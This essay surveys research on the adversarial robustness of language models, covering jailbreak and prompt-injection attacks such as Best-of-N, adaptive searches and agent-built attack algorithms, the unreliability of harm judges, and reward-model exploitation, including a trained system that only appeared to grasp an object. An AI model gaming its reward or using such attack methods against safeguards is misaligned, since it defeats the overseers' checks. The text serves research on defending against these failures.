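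One problem contains another if any solution to the first would also solve the second. Building a model that never explains how to build a bomb, whatever anyone types, contains the adversarial-example problem because the model would have to withstand every adversarial prompt. Preventing an agent from sending money to an account number found in an email does not contain it, because ordinary software can enforce that rule even if the model reading the email is easy to fool.

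Carlini's advice assumes that alignment researchers face a problem at least as hard as the one with images. He thinks so because harmful answers have no formal definition and automated search is harder with text than with images. Attackers often search for a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing, but a model that avoids this opening may still give the information another way.

In the discussion afterward, Carlini accepted that text might be easier to defend than images. A prompt may have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens, while a picture can have a million values that vary continuously. He worried more about testing, because he thought nobody knew how to check a language-model defense reliably. Nasr and colleagues have since shown that determined attackers can break many weak defenses, but if a defense survived their methods, it would still be hard to confirm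 that it works.

Some goals may be unavoidable, however. *Arguments for robustness in AI alignment* describes robustness as critical to the long-term success of alignment and rejects the objection that it "doesn't seem solvable". If a safe AI system needs robust parts, researchers who choose other problems only postpone this one. So whether they can follow Carlini's advice depends on which alignment proposals need robust models.

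### Helper models that training can exploit

FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on the attacks against KataGo, addressed this question in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use a second model, the helper, to train or check the main system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is a reward model trained on people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. The main system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

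Let Q(a) be the true quality of an answer a, and e(a) the helper's error. The main system's reward is

R(a) = Q(a) + e(a)

Training can raise R by improving the answers or by finding answers that the helper overrates. Suppose real improvement can add at most 1 point, but the helper mistakenly gives some gibberish 3 points. Training that searches thoroughly enough will settle on the gibberish, even if nobody intends an attack.

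FAR.AI points out that real reward models give high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the main system for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Human judges can also be fooled. One system learned during training to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

The table gives FAR.AI's ratings of several proposals, which it describes as subjective.

| Proposal | How it works | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
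|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Training rewards answers that the helper scores highly | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | AI helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation | The system copies examples of good behavior | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | A model trained by imitation consults copies of itself, and a new model learns from the results | High | Low | Medium |
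| Auditing tools | Tests and inspections check the system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

By these ratings, the proposals that train a system on a helper's scores come closest to having the adversarial-example problem. Imitation mostly avoids it but reaches only about human performance. Auditing is safer than training on the scores because the main system gets no direct reward for passing. That advantage shrinks if a developer changes the training after each failed audit, because each new attempt is another chance for the system to pass when it shouldn't.

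A helper only has to withstand the search that training carries out, though, not every possible attack. That search may be crude, people can correct the helper as its mistakes appear, and developers can limit what the main system learns about it. FAR.AI discusses all three possibilities but doubts they would be enough, because very simple algorithms can find adversarial examples for large networks. Its argument relies heavily on KataGo, a Go program that remained vulnerable even when it played at a superhuman level. Results from a board game cannot show how often a reward model would fail during closely monitored training.

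In March 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before developing transformative AI, meaning AI with enormous effects on society. It gave a 45 percent chance to a later solution and 35 percent to none. "Solved" was a low bar, meaning only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. These are guesses, but they imply an 80 percent chance that the first transformative systems will be vulnerable. FAR.AI therefore favored "fault tolerant" alignment, which would work even when an attacker or the main system can fool some of the models involved. This is close to Carlini's advice, although FAR.AI acknowledged that the approach still needed to be worked out.

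It also cited cryptography as a precedent for finding a solution after a long series of failures. People broke ciphers for centuries, and the encryption standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but the one adopted in 2001 was still considered secure in practice. AI could speed up the search for an equally durable defense, though it can also speed up attacks, as the algorithms in *Claudini* show.

One of FAR.AI's suggestions was to measure how quickly robustness and ordinary ability improve as models grow, which would be useful even without a working defense. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between the two will widen. In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no quantitative scaling laws for robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted one for CIFAR-10 a year later, but models that classify small photographs are a poor stand-in for the systems that worry alignment researchers.

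### Research for security and research for understanding

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state the problem more precisely rather than avoid it. Their paper appeared at ICML 2026 under the blunter title *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and they warn in the abstract that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. They argue that the move from classifiers to language models has made problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

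Machine unlearning shows what they mean. The original task was to remove the influence of a single training example x, and it had an exact definition:

unlearn(model trained on D, x) should be indistinguishable from a model trained on D without x

Here D is the full set of training data. Retraining without x meets the definition, and researchers have found other exact solutions. Today developers want a language model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons but keep its knowledge of biology. They have no single example to delete, and training a comparison model without the relevant text is very expensive. A model that stops giving the information may still hold it in its weights. Researchers also now often assume a stronger attacker, who may retrain the model to recover what it lost.

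*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that researchers published more than 400 papers on attacks against language models and more than 200 on defenses between 2023 and 2025, but have no complete mathematical account of robustness for text. Most defenses have no provable guarantees.

Rando and colleagues propose that every paper state whether it aims to improve real-world security or scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge it by that aim. In security work, an attack on a vaguely defined problem can be valuable when the harm is clear. For scientific work, they recommend studying formally defined sub-problems, as researchers did with robustness to small perturbations in images.

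Catherine Olsson had drawn much the same distinction in 2019 in *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post announcing an essay on why anyone should care about adversarial examples. She thought machine-learning experts usually knew they were studying an unsolved research problem and not a literal threat, but that journalists and policy specialists often missed this. She compared the confusion to one in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized decision-makers, where researchers also struggle to justify studying puzzles with no immediate use.

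A commenter doubted that the experts kept the two purposes apart. Many researchers studied imperceptible changes without giving a reason, and they may have presented a research puzzle as a security problem to get their papers accepted. Gilmer and colleagues' review of the threats such papers cited supports this suspicion. Olsson's distinction also does not settle which puzzles deserve the effort. She wrote that much more could be said about which approaches would yield valuable insights and which were dead ends, but her post was not about that.

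In his slides *Attacks that matter*, Carlini (2021) asked whether a paper on attacks offered new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. His examples included malware detectors and ad blockers, where an attacker may not know how the system processes its input. Limits on how much an attacker can change the input mean little for malware. He cared less that a defense was robust than "that we learn something new". By that standard, a broken defense can be good research if it shows why an approach fails.

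Research on images counts against the proposal to study formal sub-problems, since robustness to small perturbations was formally defined and still took up a decade of work. Rando and colleagues accept that such problems can be very hard, but reply that researchers who can't make progress on a well-defined problem have little hope with a vague one. Their reply holds only if the well-defined problem is also the easier one. Attackers in the image problem had full access to the model. Anthropic's filters faced attackers without that access and made measurable progress, even though their target had no formal definition.

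### Goals that a program can check

Schwinn and colleagues also blame the slow progress on badly chosen objectives. They would have researchers focus on narrow harms instead of trying to prevent all harmful output, and use proxy goals for which the correct outcome is known. In one of their examples, a model has to hide a key. Researchers can check whether an answer contains the key without having to agree on what counts as harmful. The test would still need a rule for cases where an attacker gets the model to spell the key backward or give it one character at a time.

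They also ask for experiments on open models and for shared leaderboards. Anyone can download an open model's weights and repeat a test years later, but a company may change its commercial model between two experiments. A shared leaderboard would let researchers compare defenses for language models, as RobustBench did for image classifiers.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that people sometimes get past a model with simple rephrasings that automated attacks miss. A leaderboard based on automated attacks could then give a high rank to a model that an ordinary user can break. In the prompt-injection competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in scenarios where the automated search failed, which gives this worry some support. Better search programs may reduce the problem, but a leaderboard with a fixed set of attacks would not benefit until its organizers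 added them.

The key example is also weak because a model can protect a key by recognizing one string, while instructions for making a weapon can be written in countless ways. A method that protects the key perfectly may therefore fail to block the harmful information the key represents.

Researchers have acted on some of these requests. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a shared software toolbox for experiments on the robustness of language models. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found that the tests suffer from small data sets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring, which can make it impossible to compare attacks and defenses fairly. Small samples, for example, can produce misleading differences. If an attack succeeds about half the time against each of two defenses, and researchers test each defense with 100 different requests,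 the measured success rates can easily differ by 10 percentage points by chance alone.

### Unreliable judges

Most success rates for jailbreaks also depend on a language model that judges whether an answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose authors include Schwinn, tested such judges on the output of real attacks. The researchers ran five kinds of attack against four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that one judge had classified as harmful, on a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

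The paper reports that people found only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22 percent. It prints 78 percent beside this number, but the count and the reported spread of ratings both fit 22. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection in which half the answers were harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge designed for HarmBench was right 45 percent of the time about one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58 percent of the time about another's.

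These errors matter most for attacks that try again and again. Best-of-N attacks make random changes to the characters in a request, collect many answers and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful. In this study they made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among 10,000 harmless answers it will raise about ten false alarms, so the attack will count as a success even though the model never gave harmful help. The researchers correct for this with

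corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

where precision is the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. A reported rate of 90 percent with a precision of 20 percent becomes 18 percent. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

A single flagged answer is therefore weak evidence of a jailbreak, but several are better. If each had a 22 percent chance of being truly harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten was harmful would be

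1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92 percent

The judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure may be lower. The researchers still recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

The comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult set of answers. One judge had already labeled every answer harmful, so the set included few of the plain refusals that judges recognize easily. Nobody rated the answers that the first judge had labeled safe, so the study does not measure how many successful attacks judges miss. The raters assessed willingness to help, not accuracy, so instructions that would never work could count as harmful.

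Even with these limits, the study supports the complaint that published success rates may not be comparable, but it only partly supports narrower goals as the remedy. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70 percent from either 53 or 57 percent (the paper gives both figures). Because they chose the requests using the same ratings, part of the gain may be luck, and a judge that is wrong 30 percent of the time still measures success poorly. Choosing harms that are easy to judge could also exclude important ones, such as subtle propaganda, which may be much harder to recognize than explicit violence.

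### The case for studying real attacks

Rando and colleagues raise several arguments against their own position. One is that problems look harder now because researchers have finally stopped studying artificial ones. Researchers could also put artificial limits on attacks against language models, such as letting the attacker add only a fixed number of tokens to the start of a prompt. They have mostly chosen not to, since real attackers face no such limit.

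Jailbreaks might even be easier to prevent than errors on altered pictures. A classifier must output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, so the right answer depends on the picture, whereas a ban on explaining how to make explosives can apply to a language model in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent questions, which makes it difficult to define what the model must never do.

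Supporters of current work also point out that newer models are harder to break. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but see little improvement in the worst case. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, for example, ready-made injections failed against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, but an adaptive search usually succeeded. Average robustness may still matter more to a company whose users mostly face copied attacks.

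Another argument is that a developer can combine several imperfect safeguards. Three filters that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together let through only 0.1 percent if their failures were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives reason to doubt that they are. One judge's accuracy fell to 17 percent, far below its usual level, on answers that all the other judges got wrong, so different models evidently share many errors. Rando and colleagues accept that combined safeguards protect users but object that they make outside testing harder.

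*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is closer to the supporters' side. It describes the main challenge as lowering attack success rates through better methods of finding failures, more adversarial training and new algorithms. But pre-release tests regularly miss failures, so it also calls for guidance on how much risk to accept when the evidence is incomplete and which other safeguards to add. A lower attack success rate helps developers make these decisions only if they can tell how reliable that rate is.

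### Disagreements about what makes a good milestone

Researchers on both sides want claims that others can refute. Rando and colleagues would get such claims from formal definitions, Schwinn and colleagues from repeatable experiments, and people who study deployed systems from determined attacks. These researchers disagree more about how difficult and realistic a milestone should be.

Carlini suspects that the image problem was too hard, while its defenders say it had to be hard enough to drive progress. Limiting the permitted attacks does not necessarily make a problem manageable. If an attacker may add only 20 tokens to a prompt, each chosen from 100,000, there are still 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions, too many to test. But with such a limit, everyone would know which attacks count. A proxy with a known answer also makes success easier to recognize, but it may leave out the feature that made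 the original problem difficult.

An artificial goal is worth pursuing only if the work carries over to something else, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Claudini*, AI agents developed attack algorithms by making small models produce random strings of tokens. The best of these algorithms succeeded in every prompt-injection test against a much larger model trained to resist such attacks, while the best earlier automated method succeeded in 82 percent. But the test resembled the practice task, because the attacker only had to make the model write one fixed word.

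Carlini and colleagues designed *AutoAdvExBench* to test AI agents on a job that security researchers already do, rather than on a proxy for it. A simplified version could have been misleading, because the agents did much better on defenses rewritten as exercises than on the original research code.

Results on open models are easy to repeat, which Schwinn and colleagues want, but they may not apply to the commercial systems that many people use.
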